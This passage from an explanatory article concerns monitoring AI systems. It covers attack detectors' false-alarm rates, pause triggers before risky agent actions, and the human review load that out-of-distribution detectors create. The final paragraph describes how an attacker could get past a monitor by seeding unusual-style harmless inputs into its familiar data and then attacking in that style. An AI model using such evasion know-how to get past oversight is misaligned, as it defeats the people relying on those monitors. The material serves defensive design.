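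A person may recognise a danger that no model has learned, but only if there are few enough cases to read carefully. Shire and Kim calculated that if only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, 7% of the prompts their DeBERTa detector flagged would be real attacks, and 4% for DistilBERT. Both detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on familiar data. A reviewer who sees 13 false alarms for every attack may start approving prompts without reading them.

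For AI agents, the system can hold a single action instead of the whole conversation. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a pause before any action that lacks necessary information, depends on something the agent can't confirm, or makes a serious commitment without approval. The agent names what is missing, then asks the user, runs one limited check or hands the task to a person. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, this approach blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios usable.

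The triggers are useful for unfamiliar requests because they depend on what the action requires, not on how confident a model is. A rule that nobody may switch off a machine's safety system without approval would stop the sabotage request even if its harm score were 0.0001. But somebody has to write a rule for each dangerous action, so the rules won't cover actions nobody thought of.

### The review load

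The results from Feng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much work a detector creates. Suppose a million inputs arrive, all of them harmless, and 2% are unfamiliar in the way their Swahili conversations were. With or without a detector, the monitor flags 9,800 (1%) of the 980,000 familiar inputs. Without a detector, it flags none of the 20,000 unfamiliar ones. With the distance-based detector, it flags 19,680 of them (98.4%), or 1,520 (7.6%) once the developer adds 20 Swahili examples to the familiar data.

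| Monitor | Familiar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 |
| With distance detector | 9,800 | 19,680 | 29,480 |
| With distance detector, after the update | 9,800 | 1,520 | 11,320 |

At two minutes per case, the detector raises the review work from about 41 eight-hour days to 123, and the update brings it down to 47. If a stronger model could clear 90% of the flags first, people would review about 2,900 cases before the update and 1,100 after it. With the costs used earlier, the 19,680 extra reviews cost as much as 39 missed harms. Before the update, the detector would be worth using in real traffic if it led reviewers to at least 40 harmful inputs that the guard model had missed.

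The update works so well here because all the unfamiliar inputs are of one kind. If the 20,000 inputs were split evenly among a thousand kinds, reviewers would have read nearly all of them by the time they had 20 examples of any given kind. Real traffic probably lies in between. A new language or product feature brings many similar inputs, so an update is soon worthwhile, but reviewers have to read every one-off input.

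Updating is also the riskiest step, because it would probably make harmful inputs of the same kind look more familiar too, as with Swahili. An attacker could exploit this by sending harmless messages in an unusual style, waiting for the developer to add them, and then sending an attack in that style. If the guard model can't tell harmful examples of the new kind from harmless ones, it is safer to keep sending that kind of input to review, or to retrain the guard model on labelled examples of both before updating.
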